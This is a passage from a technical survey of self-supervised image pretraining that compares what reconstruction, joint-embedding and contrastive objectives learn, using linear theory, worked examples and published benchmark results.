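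They also measured how many labels pretraining saves. If a pretrained network with $n$ labels is as accurate as one trained from scratch with $\hat{n}$ labels, the utility of pretraining is $\hat{n}/n - 1$. For example, if the pretrained network needs 100 labels and the other needs 500, the utility is 4. Utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels became plentiful, so the choice of encoder matters most when labelled data is scarce.

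The ranking of the methods also depended on how the encoder was reused. On the most varied images, a linear probe identified the object 74.5% of the time with the method that matches augmented copies, 69.0% with the one that matches lightness and colour, and 32.9% with rotation prediction. After fine-tuning, the method that matches augmented copies was less useful than the other two. A linear probe measures how useful the encoder is when frozen, so it can be a bad guide to choosing one for fine-tuning.

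Those methods are now old and the networks were small, but the ranking of current encoders also changes with the task. The *DINOv3* report (2025) compares linear probes on DINOv3, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP 2, which learns from images with captions. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 89.1% against 88.4%, but DINOv3 does much better on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, with an error score of 19.6 against 30.0. *TIPSv2* (2026) introduces an encoder that improves on earlier ones in segmentation and depth but does less well on ImageNet. According to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), a single encoder usually excels in only one or two areas. Encoders that are good at classification and at supplying images to language models often do poorly on tasks that need an answer for every pixel, while those that excel at pixel-level tasks tend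 to be weak with language. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) finds that the encoders most helpful for training image generators are those that preserve the spatial layout of the image, whatever their classification accuracy.

Worst-group rankings also change between datasets. Rammohan and colleagues compared five self-supervised families, using ordinary probes on crops around the main object. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 had the highest worst-group accuracy at 95.3%, against 92.8% for DINOv3. On eight kinds of animal photographed in unfamiliar settings, DINOv3 led with 76.4% in the worst class, against 70.8% for DINOv2. The masked autoencoder was last on all five datasets, with 37.2% on Waterbirds. These encoders differ in size and training data as well as in objective. The probes were also unbalanced, so the masked autoencoder's low score on Waterbirds could reflect features the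 probe didn't use as much as features the encoder lacks.

*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, because it compares encoders on outdoor scenes while holding encoder size and later training fixed. Masked-image and other self-supervised encoders scored highest, followed by encoders trained on captions, and then one trained to predict images piece by piece. The gap between top and bottom was 4.7 points. Public encoders usually differ in their pretraining data too, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

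The measured worst case depends heavily on which tasks are included. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) presents an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels and judges it mainly on depth, 3D reconstruction and segmentation, on the grounds that other kinds of model now handle classification better. That choice is reasonable for some users, but it leaves out tasks on which such an encoder might do badly. In the ResNet-50 table above, dropping the X-rays would cut the largest shortfall of Barlow Twins from 25% to 14% and leave SimCLR as the worst of the pretrained networks. Choosing the tasks before looking at any scores is therefore safer.

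## Predicting what a reconstruction objective will learn

A reconstruction objective favours whatever varies most from one image to the next, whether or not it relates to the label. An encoder with limited capacity can therefore fail to learn the core feature.

### A case with two coordinates

Suppose that each image consists of only two numbers. The background has variance 9, the object has variance 1, and the two are independent with mean zero. The label is the sign of the object coordinate. A linear encoder whose output is a single number has to choose between them:

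| The encoder keeps | Squared error | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 50% |
| Object | 9 | 100% |

If the encoder keeps the background, the decoder can only output the mean for the object, so the average error is the object's variance. Keeping the object instead makes the error the background's variance, which is nine times as large. If the encoder measures the image along a direction at angle $\theta$ from the background axis, the error is $1 + 8\sin^2\theta$, so any turn towards the object raises the loss.

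The encoder has in effect carried out principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* that linear autoencoders in general learn representations closely related to PCA. The result therefore depends on the units of each coordinate. Multiplying the object coordinate by 4 raises its variance to 16, and the encoder would then keep the object, although the images contain the same information. The result also depends on how many numbers the encoder outputs. With two, it keeps both coordinates and the probe is perfect.

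*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), a toy study, illustrates how training for reconstruction can hurt and how allowing more components can help. The task was to compress 20 noisy measurements into four numbers that track a hidden state. Autoencoders trained for reconstruction did worse than untrained random projections. Latent prediction, a joint-embedding method that predicts one part's representation from another's, did considerably better. But PCA separated signal from noise extremely well when it had more components, and its fifth through eighth components did better than latent prediction. PCA doesn't show which components are signal and which are noise, so someone still has to work out which ones to use.

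### Measuring the mismatch on real images

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, propose a way to measure how far a dataset resembles the two-coordinate case. Let $X$ hold one image per column and $Y$ the matching labels. Then $X^\top X$ records how similar each pair of images is in its pixels, and $Y^\top Y$ records which pairs share a label. If $P$ contains the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, sorted by how much pixel variance they explain, and $P_{1:k}$ contains the first $k$ of them, then

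$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\|Y^\top Y\,P_{1:k}\|_F^2}{\|Y^\top Y\,P\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In words, alignment is the share of the recoverable label structure that survives when a linear encoder keeps the $k$ directions that are best for reconstruction. It runs from 0 to 1. In the two-coordinate case, it is about 0 at $k=1$ and exactly 1 at $k=2$.

Balestriero and LeCun calculated this alignment measure for seven datasets. For images without a background, alignment was high even when $k$ was only 20% of the number of input dimensions. It was lower for small photographs, and lower with 100 classes than with 10. On TinyImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs in 200 classes, alignment rose only in proportion to $k$, so an encoder would need as many dimensions as the image to keep all the label structure.

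They also trained a small ResNet on filtered TinyImageNet images to check where the information lies for a nonlinear network. The network reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which hold 20%. The shares exceed 100% because the two sets overlap. The low-variance set also contains far more directions, since variance in photographs falls off steeply, so a single low-variance direction isn't necessarily more informative than a single high-variance one. The experiment does show that squared error puts most of its weight on the part of the image that is less useful for classification. Calling that part "uninformative" is too strong, though, because the network reached 45% accuracy with it, while guessing among 200 classes gives 0.5%.

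Autoencoders also learn high-variance directions first. Balestriero and LeCun found that convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned low-variance directions exponentially more slowly, in line with the exponential fall in variance across directions. This explains why an encoder can keep improving at classification long after its reconstructions look good. The original masked autoencoder, for example, was still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

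A low reconstruction error does not show that an encoder is good. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one with only a reconstruction loss and the other with an added classification loss on the encoder's output. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, yet classification accuracy at a given error could range from 50% to almost 90%. The more accurate autoencoders used labels, so this isn't a method for self-supervised pretraining. But it shows that the features needed for classification can affect the reconstruction loss too little for us to tell from the loss whether the encoder has learned them.

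Someone with a few thousand labelled images can calculate the alignment curve before pretraining. If the curve rises slowly, an encoder of the planned size may lose label information. This prediction is less precise for deep networks. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the linear analysis also holds for a high-capacity encoder at the start of training, but that it holds throughout training only if the decoder is linear.

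### Data whose largest variation carries the signal

In some data, the features that vary most are also the core features. In an image of handwriting on plain paper, for example, most of the pixel variance comes from the ink. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) reports that the high-variance directions of handwritten lines contain the information needed for transcription, so the bias toward high-variance features that harms reconstruction on photographs helps it here.

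*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared masked autoencoders with latent prediction in seven combinations of dataset and task, and the masked autoencoders generally did better. This may be because brain scans have standard framing and little scenery, but the comparison didn't test that explanation.

### Why masking helps and Gaussian noise does not

An autoencoder's downstream performance depends heavily on the kind of corruption it has to undo. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not change downstream performance on any task.

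The closed-form solution that Van Assel and colleagues derive makes the reason easy to see. Suppose that an image direction has variance $\lambda$ and that the corruption adds variance $v$ along it. When signal, noise and corruption share the same axes, a linear encoder trained for reconstruction keeps the directions with the highest values of

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda + v}}.$$

If $v$ is the same everywhere, this score always rises with $\lambda$, so the ranking doesn't change. In the two-coordinate case with $v = 16$, the background scores $9/5 = 1.8$ and the object about 0.24, so the encoder still keeps the background. It would keep the object instead only if the corruption affected the background more than the object.

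Masking works differently because the encoder never receives the pixels that it has to restore. Suppose an image has one background pixel with variance 9 and two object pixels that always have the same value, each with variance 1. Without masking, keeping the background removes 9 units of error and keeping the object removes 2. When one pixel is hidden at a time, each object pixel can be predicted from the other, but the background and object pixels don't help predict each other, so the encoder can lower the loss only by keeping the object.

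*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) contrasts reconstruction without masking, which rewards total variance, with masked prediction, which rewards correlations between different coordinates. It proves that, for a linear model of data with shared structure and uneven noise, PCA can fail to recover any of that structure when some coordinates are noisy enough.

Masking does not stop a model from learning a background that is itself predictable. If the background fills two identical pixels instead of one, the model can predict each from the other, and keeping the background is again the best way to lower the loss. Water, grass and sky are predictable in this way. Masking should therefore be good at removing sensor noise and unpredictable fine detail, but much worse at removing the scenery in Waterbirds.

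The best mask also depends on the data. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear calculations, masking raised alignment on CIFAR-100, where alignment had been poor. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, every mask larger than a single pixel lowered it. We can predict without labels that Gaussian noise will have no effect, but choosing the right mask requires some knowledge of the task.

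In larger experiments, the size of the masked blocks strongly affected accuracy. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* points out that a network can fill in single small patches by copying from their neighbours. Hiding blocks of 2×2 patches instead, with the same 75% of the image masked, raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 19 percentage points. This test gives each image the label of the training images with the most similar vectors. Blocks of 8×8 patches gave poor results because the missing regions became impossible to predict.

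### How closely augmentations must match the irrelevant features

Van Assel and colleagues put reconstruction and joint embedding into the same linear model, which makes it possible to calculate when each will discard irrelevant features. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each image is the sum of a signal and noise. The signal occupies $k$ directions, with strength (variance) $s_j$ in direction $j$. Irrelevant noise occupies all the other directions, with variance $g_i$ in direction $i$. The encoder has exactly $k$ output numbers, so it succeeds if it keeps the signal directions and nothing else.
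2. The augmentation adds random variation with variance $t$, which may differ between directions. It also adds $\alpha$ times a fresh draw of the same kind of noise that the images contain. The number $\alpha$ is the alignment between augmentation and noise. At $\alpha = 0$, this second part is absent. At $\alpha = 1$, it varies the irrelevant features as much as they vary across the dataset.
3. With unlimited data, reconstruction keeps the directions with the highest $\lambda/\sqrt{\lambda+v}$, as before. Joint embedding keeps those with the highest $\lambda/(\lambda+v)$, the share of the variance across views that comes from differences between images.
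4. Each method succeeds if its lowest-scoring signal direction still beats its highest-scoring noise direction.

Solving for $\alpha$ gives one threshold for reconstruction (RC) and one for joint embedding (JE):

$$\alpha^2_{\text{RC}} = \max_i\left(\frac{g_i}{\eta^2} - \frac{t_i}{g_i} - 1\right), \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{JE}} = \max_i\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{t_i}{g_i}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest value of $s_j/\sqrt{s_j+t_j}$ over the signal directions and $\delta$ is the smallest value of $s_j/(s_j+t_j)$. The method works when $\alpha^2$ is above its threshold.

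For a worked example, take one signal direction with strength 1. Let the augmentation's general part have variance 1 on the signal and 0 on the noise. Then $\eta^2 = \delta = 1/2$, and the thresholds are:

| Noise variance | Reconstruction needs $\alpha^2$ above | Joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 17 | 1 |

When the noise variance is 4, an augmentation for reconstruction has to vary the background with more than seven times its natural variance, while any variance above the natural level is enough for joint embedding. When the noise variance is 0.5, reconstruction needs almost no augmentation, but joint embedding needs as much as before. With one signal direction, reconstruction needs stronger augmentation than joint embedding exactly when the noise is stronger than the signal. Reconstruction is therefore safer when irrelevant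 features are weak and nobody knows which augmentations would suit the data, while joint embedding is safer when irrelevant features are strong.

The joint-embedding threshold doesn't depend on the size of the noise because its score is a ratio. *VJEPA* (2026) similarly compares reconstruction to PCA and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in which two sets of measurements are most correlated. It concludes that latent prediction will ignore noise of any magnitude. This holds for noise that changes unpredictably between the input and the prediction target, like the distracting signal in its experiment. But a background that appears in both views is correlated across them, so a joint-embedding encoder will keep it unless the augmentation changes it enough.

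Joint embedding has no advantage if the augmentation is poor. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, its score also rises with $\lambda$, so it keeps the same high-variance directions as PCA. Its advantage comes from making better use of an augmentation that targets the irrelevant features.

### Why more unlabelled data does not remove the requirement

Supervised learning can overcome a badly matched augmentation in this model because many images with the same label have different backgrounds. As the dataset grows, the measured correlation between the label and an irrelevant background shrinks to zero, and so does the weight a linear classifier gives the background.

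Self-supervised learning has no such outside target. A reconstruction decoder has to restore the background as part of the image, and a joint-embedding model can use the background to match two views of the same image. More images give a more precise estimate of how much the background varies, but they don't make the background less useful for the pretext task.

More data can still help once the augmentation is suitable. Esser and colleagues give a toy example with two classes of points on intersecting discs. They varied the number of unlabelled points from 10 to 1,000 and trained a classifier on 15 labelled ones. Adding unlabelled points improved classification with VICReg, a joint-embedding method, but not with kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA. VICReg improved especially when the augmentation rotated each point within its own disc. That augmentation requires knowing which disc a point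 belongs to, and such information is rarely available for real unlabelled data.

The linear theory assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the signal, but in datasets such as Waterbirds the two are correlated, since waterbirds appear mostly on water. The theory can help predict whether an encoder will discard the bird in order to represent the background, but not how far a probe trained on biased labels will rely on the background if the encoder represents both.

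### Tests on deep networks

Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on deep networks by corrupting the pretraining images at severities from 1 to 5. The table shows how much linear-probe accuracy fell, as a percentage of accuracy at severity 1. MAE is the masked autoencoder, and BYOL is a joint-embedding method that, like DINO, avoids collapse without pushing different images apart.

| Method | Network | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average |
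|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 27.3% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 12.4% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 12.4% |

These are relative drops. With Gaussian noise, for example, MAE's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.8%, a loss of 16.8 percentage points. MAE and DINO used the same vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. BYOL used a convolutional network, so its result mixes the effects of the objective and the architecture.

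It is unclear which dataset these figures come from. It is given as ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in the main text, but as ImageNet in the results table's caption and the appendix. The comparison between methods holds either way, but comparing the accuracies with ImageNet results from elsewhere would be unwise.

The test supports the prediction that degrading images hurts reconstruction more, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism, because pixelation and blur remove detail from the object as well as adding irrelevant variation. Gaussian noise matches the theory more closely, and MAE lost about twice as much as DINO there too.

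In a second experiment, Van Assel and colleagues tested the effect of matching the augmentation to the noise by corrupting CIFAR-10 images and adding a mild version of the same corruption to the augmentations. With heavy fog, this raised VICReg's accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9%. Across 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, it helped SimCLR, a contrastive method, in 67.5% of cases. The exceptions included spatter, which can hide the object. This experiment used only joint-embedding methods, so the claim that reconstruction needs a closer match rests on the linear experiments.

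### Comparisons under equal conditions

In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) avoided most of the differences between published encoders by training the same image encoder on the same videos for 80,000 updates with each objective. They then froze each trained encoder and trained small networks on top. I-JEPA, in the table below, is a latent-prediction method, which means it predicts the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels.

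| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap (Pascal VOC) | Indoor depth error | Camera rotation accuracy | Point tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 54.7 | 0.97 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3 | 38.1 | 1.11 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| MAE | 42.7 | 28.5 | 1.20 | 86.2 | 70.3 |

MAE is worst on classification and segmentation but by far the best at estimating how the camera turned between two frames. The pixel target is a more likely cause of this gap than crop matching, because an image encoder trained to remove noise from pixels scored 84.7, close to MAE. DINOv2 matches differently cropped views, which could reward ignoring position, but this can't fully explain its lower score because I-JEPA doesn't match cropped views and does even worse.

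The short schedule probably puts MAE at a disadvantage. If autoencoders learn the features most useful for classification last, ending training after 80,000 updates may be too early. The original MAE was trained for about 500,000. Equal numbers of updates also don't mean equal computation, because the objectives process different numbers of views.

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) includes results for longer training in a table of frozen encoders. After 1,600 passes through ImageNet, MAE reached 68.0%, 76.0% and 77.2% ImageNet accuracy with three sizes of network. I-JEPA reached 72.9%, 77.5% and 79.3% after 300 to 600 passes. MAE therefore came within 1.5 to 4.9 points of I-JEPA, but needed far more training to do so.

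MAE and I-JEPA differ more on some tasks than they do on average. With the largest network, MAE identified plant and animal species with 32.9% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for I-JEPA, but it counted objects in rendered scenes more accurately (90.5% compared with 86.7%). Balestriero and LeCun's measure would predict the species result, since alignment falls as classes become finer.

### How much fine-tuning recovers

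Defenders of reconstruction can reply that it shouldn't be judged with a frozen encoder. Balestriero and LeCun themselves cite a rise in MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 70% to 84% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore recovers much of the gap for someone who has plenty of labels and is willing to update the encoder. The gain doesn't prove that the features were present beforehand, since fine-tuning can also add them.

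Latent prediction keeps its advantage when labels are few. Giakoumoglou and colleagues list results for fine-tuning on 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 images per class. With the two larger networks, MAE reached 67.1% and 71.5%, while I-JEPA reached 69.4% and 73.3%. These gaps of about two points are similar to the gaps between the frozen encoders. Even in a large dataset, a rare group such as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set may have too few examples for fine-tuning to supply a feature that the encoder lacks.

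Sometimes the features are present but not in the final layer. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* found that the best features of a large MAE with 32 blocks appeared as early as the 20th block, probably because the decoder is too small and the last part of the encoder is also used to produce pixels. Increasing the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, although making it wider as well gave worse results. An evaluation of a pretrained masked autoencoder should therefore probe the intermediate layers too, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

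### Pixel prediction at scale

The same work, from Meta, is the strongest recent case for predicting pixels. Its encoder, Pixio, is a masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion web images, with a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and several summary vectors per image instead of one. These changes were needed as well as the scale, since the original design trained on the same images had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 37.9% on ImageNet, compared with 59.5% with the changes.

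With the encoder frozen, Pixio had an error of 0.27 on indoor depth estimation, against 0.32 for a somewhat larger DINOv3. With only a linear layer on top, the errors were 0.37 and 0.56. Pixio was also better at reconstructing indoor scenes in three dimensions, and the two models performed almost equally well at segmentation. Pixio did worse in linear probing on ImageNet, but the gap narrowed substantially when the researchers fine-tuned only the last block of each encoder. Part of the gap may come from the data, since ImageNet images made up 10% of DINOv3's training set and Pixio's developers did not deliberately include any.

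In Englert and Dubbelman's experiment, by contrast, MAE was worse than DINOv2 at estimating depth. Pixio had a much larger network, more data, longer training and a better design, and its comparison with DINOv3 doesn't separate these factors. We shouldn't expect a small masked autoencoder with a short training run to match Pixio.

### Combining the two objectives

If reconstruction and joint embedding preserve different features, training on both could improve the worst task. The evidence so far is encouraging but uneven. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026) trained encoders of patient records with reconstruction, latent prediction, or both. It tested them on eight tasks, measuring the chance that a random positive case ranked above a random negative one. With linear probes, the combination beat reconstruction alone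 by 1.7 percentage points and latent prediction alone by 2.1. After fine-tuning, its lead over reconstruction shrank to 0.9 points.

For text, *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) combined latent prediction with masked-word prediction in one encoder. It reported advantages in representation geometry that linear-probe accuracy alone doesn't capture, so the practical benefit is harder to judge. The brain-scan comparison found that the effect of adding objectives depended on the task.

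Englert and Dubbelman found that adding MAE to DINOv2 improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and segmentation by 0.4 to 0.7, with mixed results on depth. DINOv2 already predicts the representations of masked patches, which may leave less for MAE to add. Adding noise removal, a different pixel objective, mostly made results worse.

Combining DINOv2 with a masked autoencoder for video had a much larger effect on the worst task. Across nine measures of classification, segmentation, camera movement and tracking, the largest shortfall from the best of the three models was 45.5 points for DINOv2 alone, 43.5 for the video autoencoder alone and 13.0 for the combination. The combination kept DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet and raised its camera rotation accuracy from 45.2% to 81.6%, though the video autoencoder alone reached 90.7%.

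Much of that gain depended on weights outside the image encoder. The video model also has a module that compares frames. Without that module's pretrained weights, the combination's rotation accuracy fell to 53.3%, while the video autoencoder still scored 84.4%. Someone who plans to keep only the image encoder from a combined model should therefore test that encoder alone.

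## Predicting and correcting what a contrastive objective will learn

A contrastive objective favours features that differ between images and survive augmentation. Once a few such features are enough to match the views, learning others does little to reduce the loss, even if a downstream task depends on them.

### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR and most other contrastive methods minimise a loss called InfoNCE. Training starts from one view of an image, the anchor $x$. A second view of the same image, $x^+$, is the positive, and views of $m$ other images, $x_1^-, \dots, x_m^-$, are the negatives. The encoder outputs vectors of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Let $s^+$ be the anchor's similarity to the positive and $s_i^-$ its similarity to the $i$-th negative. The loss is the average over anchors of

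$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^m e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

The task is to identify which of the $m+1$ candidates comes from the same image as the anchor. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the most similar negatives count. Each negative's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{\text{similarity}/\tau}$. A negative with similarity 0.9 outweighs one with similarity 0 by about 6 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, and by about 8,100 to 1 at 0.1.

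A low temperature concentrates training on hard negatives, the images that the encoder can barely tell from the anchor. Suppose that the positive has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and all 510 negatives have similarity 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.06, and swapping one negative for an image with similarity 0.8 raises it to 0.36. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is about 4.45 before and after the same swap.

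With very many negatives, the loss splits into two terms. The alignment term is the average squared distance between two views of the same image. The uniformity term is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so an encoder can do well on both with any feature that varies enough between images and stays the same across views.

### How little shared information is enough

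In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2021), Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets that let them control how strongly an easy feature competed with a harder one. In one, each image shows two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy on the fixed-size digit, in per cent.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
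|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Training with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the encoder's accuracy on the small digit fell from almost perfect to little better than an untrained network's, while its accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. The difference in size caused the drop. Crowding can't explain it, because SimCLR still scored about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size.

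In another dataset, Chen and colleagues added extra channels to each image that held a random number, written as a string of bits. Augmentation did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. Just a few bits made probe accuracy on the image itself collapse. This happened on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at every batch size from 128 to 1,024 and with several contrastive losses.

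Simple arithmetic partly explains why larger batches didn't solve the problem. Ten shared bits narrow a batch of 1,024 images to about two candidates, so the model needs little information from the picture itself to find the match. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to restore the difficulty, and the required batch soon exceeds the dataset.

Dropping the explicit negatives doesn't seem to help either, since BYOL, which has none, suffered in a preliminary test. A variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input, was barely affected.

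The third dataset had digits printed over ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits grew, SimCLR got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects, while a network trained on object labels hardly changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all three datasets are artificial. Ordinary photographs rarely contain a feature as clean as a random number, though watermarks, scanner imprints and hospital typefaces come fairly close.

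### Why a minimal loss does not rule out suppression

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) defines feature suppression exactly. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of embeddings is the same for every value of the feature. If circles and squares produce the same distribution, for example, no classifier can recover shape from the embeddings. A low linear-probe score doesn't prove suppression, because a nonlinear classifier might still recover the feature. At the opposite extreme, an encoder distinguishes a feature if different values produce embeddings that never overlap.

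Their Proposition 1 shows that an encoder that suppresses a feature and one that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that each image combines $n$ independent features, and that the values of each feature spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. Assume also that an encoder can always work out the original features from an augmented view.
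2. For each feature $k$, construct an encoder that outputs the value of feature $k$ and ignores everything else.
3. Both views of an image then get the same vector, so the alignment term is zero.
4. The embeddings inherit the uniform distribution of feature $k$, so the uniformity term is also at its minimum.
5. All $n$ encoders therefore reach the minimum. The one built on feature $j$ distinguishes it, and each of the others suppresses it.

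Even the encoder that keeps feature $j$ suppresses the other $n-1$ features. This result depends heavily on the uniformity assumption. Ten shapes can't cover a sphere, so an encoder that used only shape would put all the circles at one point and could lower its loss by using colour as well. The proposition shows that suppression can occur even with perfect optimisation, but not how often it will happen or which feature will be suppressed.

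To look for the effect in trained networks, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature, the images of coloured, textured shapes that Hermann and Lampinen used, and 7 on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour and at digits, but worse at shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. Selecting encoders for low loss would therefore have picked those that were worst at the harder features.

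The 33 encoders differed in temperature and in how hard their negatives were, but the researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. An encoder trained at 0.5 had therefore optimised the same quantity used to score it, so the correlation may partly reflect the choice of temperature. The correlation also doesn't show that shape gets worse as one encoder's loss falls during training.

Temperature affected which features the encoders learned. With a high temperature and easy negatives, they represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature and using harder negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Proposition 2 explains this trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, that feature can't help to identify the positive, and every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it. Hard negatives are images that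 look alike in the features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them pushes it towards new features and away from the old ones.

Texture was always easier to decode than shape in these encoders. Hermann and Lampinen found that shape was easier to decode in both supervised and untrained networks. The most likely reason for the difference is that SimCLR's random crops cut shapes apart but leave texture intact. Decoding features from an untrained network is therefore a less reliable way to predict what a network will learn from contrastive pretraining than from supervised training, unless one also checks which features survive the augmentations.

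### Local minima or small weights

Proposition 1 does not explain why training should end at a suppressing encoder when another has an equally low loss. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, blame poor local minima. Appending 50 zeros to each output vector of the best possible 50-dimensional encoder leaves all the similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, and the gradient along the new coordinates is zero. Li and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the curvature of the loss, this padded encoder is a saddle point or a local minimum among encoders with 100 outputs, even though it contains no more information than the original. They also calculate that the lowest achievable loss hardly falls beyond about 200 dimensions, so escaping such a point would reduce the loss very little.

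The proof shows that such points exist, but not that training reaches them. An encoder with random initial weights uses all its outputs from the start, and gradient descent can usually escape a saddle point.

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point instead to simplicity bias, in the form of a preference for small weights. They analyse a linear encoder with $p$ outputs and a simplified contrastive loss. Each image contains a class feature, a subclass feature and one of several irrelevant features, such as a type of background. Many encoders reach the minimum loss, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

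By their Theorem 5.1, this solution keeps only the $p$ features with the largest variance across the dataset, counting a constant term as one feature with variance 1. Suppose the subclass has variance 1, two backgrounds have variances 0.8 and 0.6, and the class has variance 0.5. With three or four outputs, the minimum-norm encoder does not represent the class at all, although another encoder with the same loss does. With five outputs, the minimum-norm encoder represents all of these features, including the class.

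Theorem 5.4 shows that the minimum-norm solution can ignore the class feature however many outputs the encoder has. The theorem assumes that there are so many irrelevant features that each training image has its own, and that augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant one unchanged. The result resembles Van Assel and colleagues' finding for joint embedding, where the encoder keeps the features that augmentation changes least in relative terms.

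The accounts make different predictions, which one can check:

| Explanation | Loss of a suppressing encoder | Effect of a larger embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local minima | Slightly above the minimum | Little or none |
| The loss permits suppression | Can equal the minimum | No prediction |
| Preference for small weights | Equals the minimum | Helps if irrelevant features are few, but not if each image has its own and augmentation preserves it |

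Robinson's encoders with a lower loss did worse on shape, which is evidence against the local-minimum account, but the temperature problem weakens that evidence. Experiments that vary embedding size are more informative. Li and colleagues used images of a digit placed on a randomly chosen photograph, and SimCLR identified the digit with 16.0% accuracy with 512 outputs and 15.8% with 1,024. The local-minimum account predicts this result, but Theorem 5.4 does too, because the backgrounds are varied and mostly survive augmentation.

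The preference for small weights predicts that a larger embedding will help when images contain few random bits but not when they contain many. Local minima alone don't predict this pattern. Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 images and widened the network from 4 to 128 units, which also enlarged its embedding. Accuracy on the finer classes rose from 34.4% to 76.7%. With one random bit on CIFAR-100, it rose from 11.7% to 38.5%. On handwritten digits, a larger embedding helped when there were few random bits but not when there were 15, which is enough to give almost every image in a batch a different number.

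The small-weights account fits the evidence best. It is compatible with Proposition 1 because several encoders achieve the same loss, and simplicity bias determines which one is learned. But a wider network is more capable in general, so embedding size may not explain all of the CIFAR gains. The theorems also describe a linear encoder's minimum-norm solution, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether gradient descent finds that solution for this kind of loss.

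These results suggest checking three things about each known surface feature before a pretraining run: whether it survives the augmentations better than the core feature does, how many images in a batch share its value, and whether a simple decoder can read it from an untrained network. A feature that survives better, is nearly unique to each image and is easy to decode will probably suppress the core feature. These checks require only a small labelled sample and no pretraining.

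### Changing the loss

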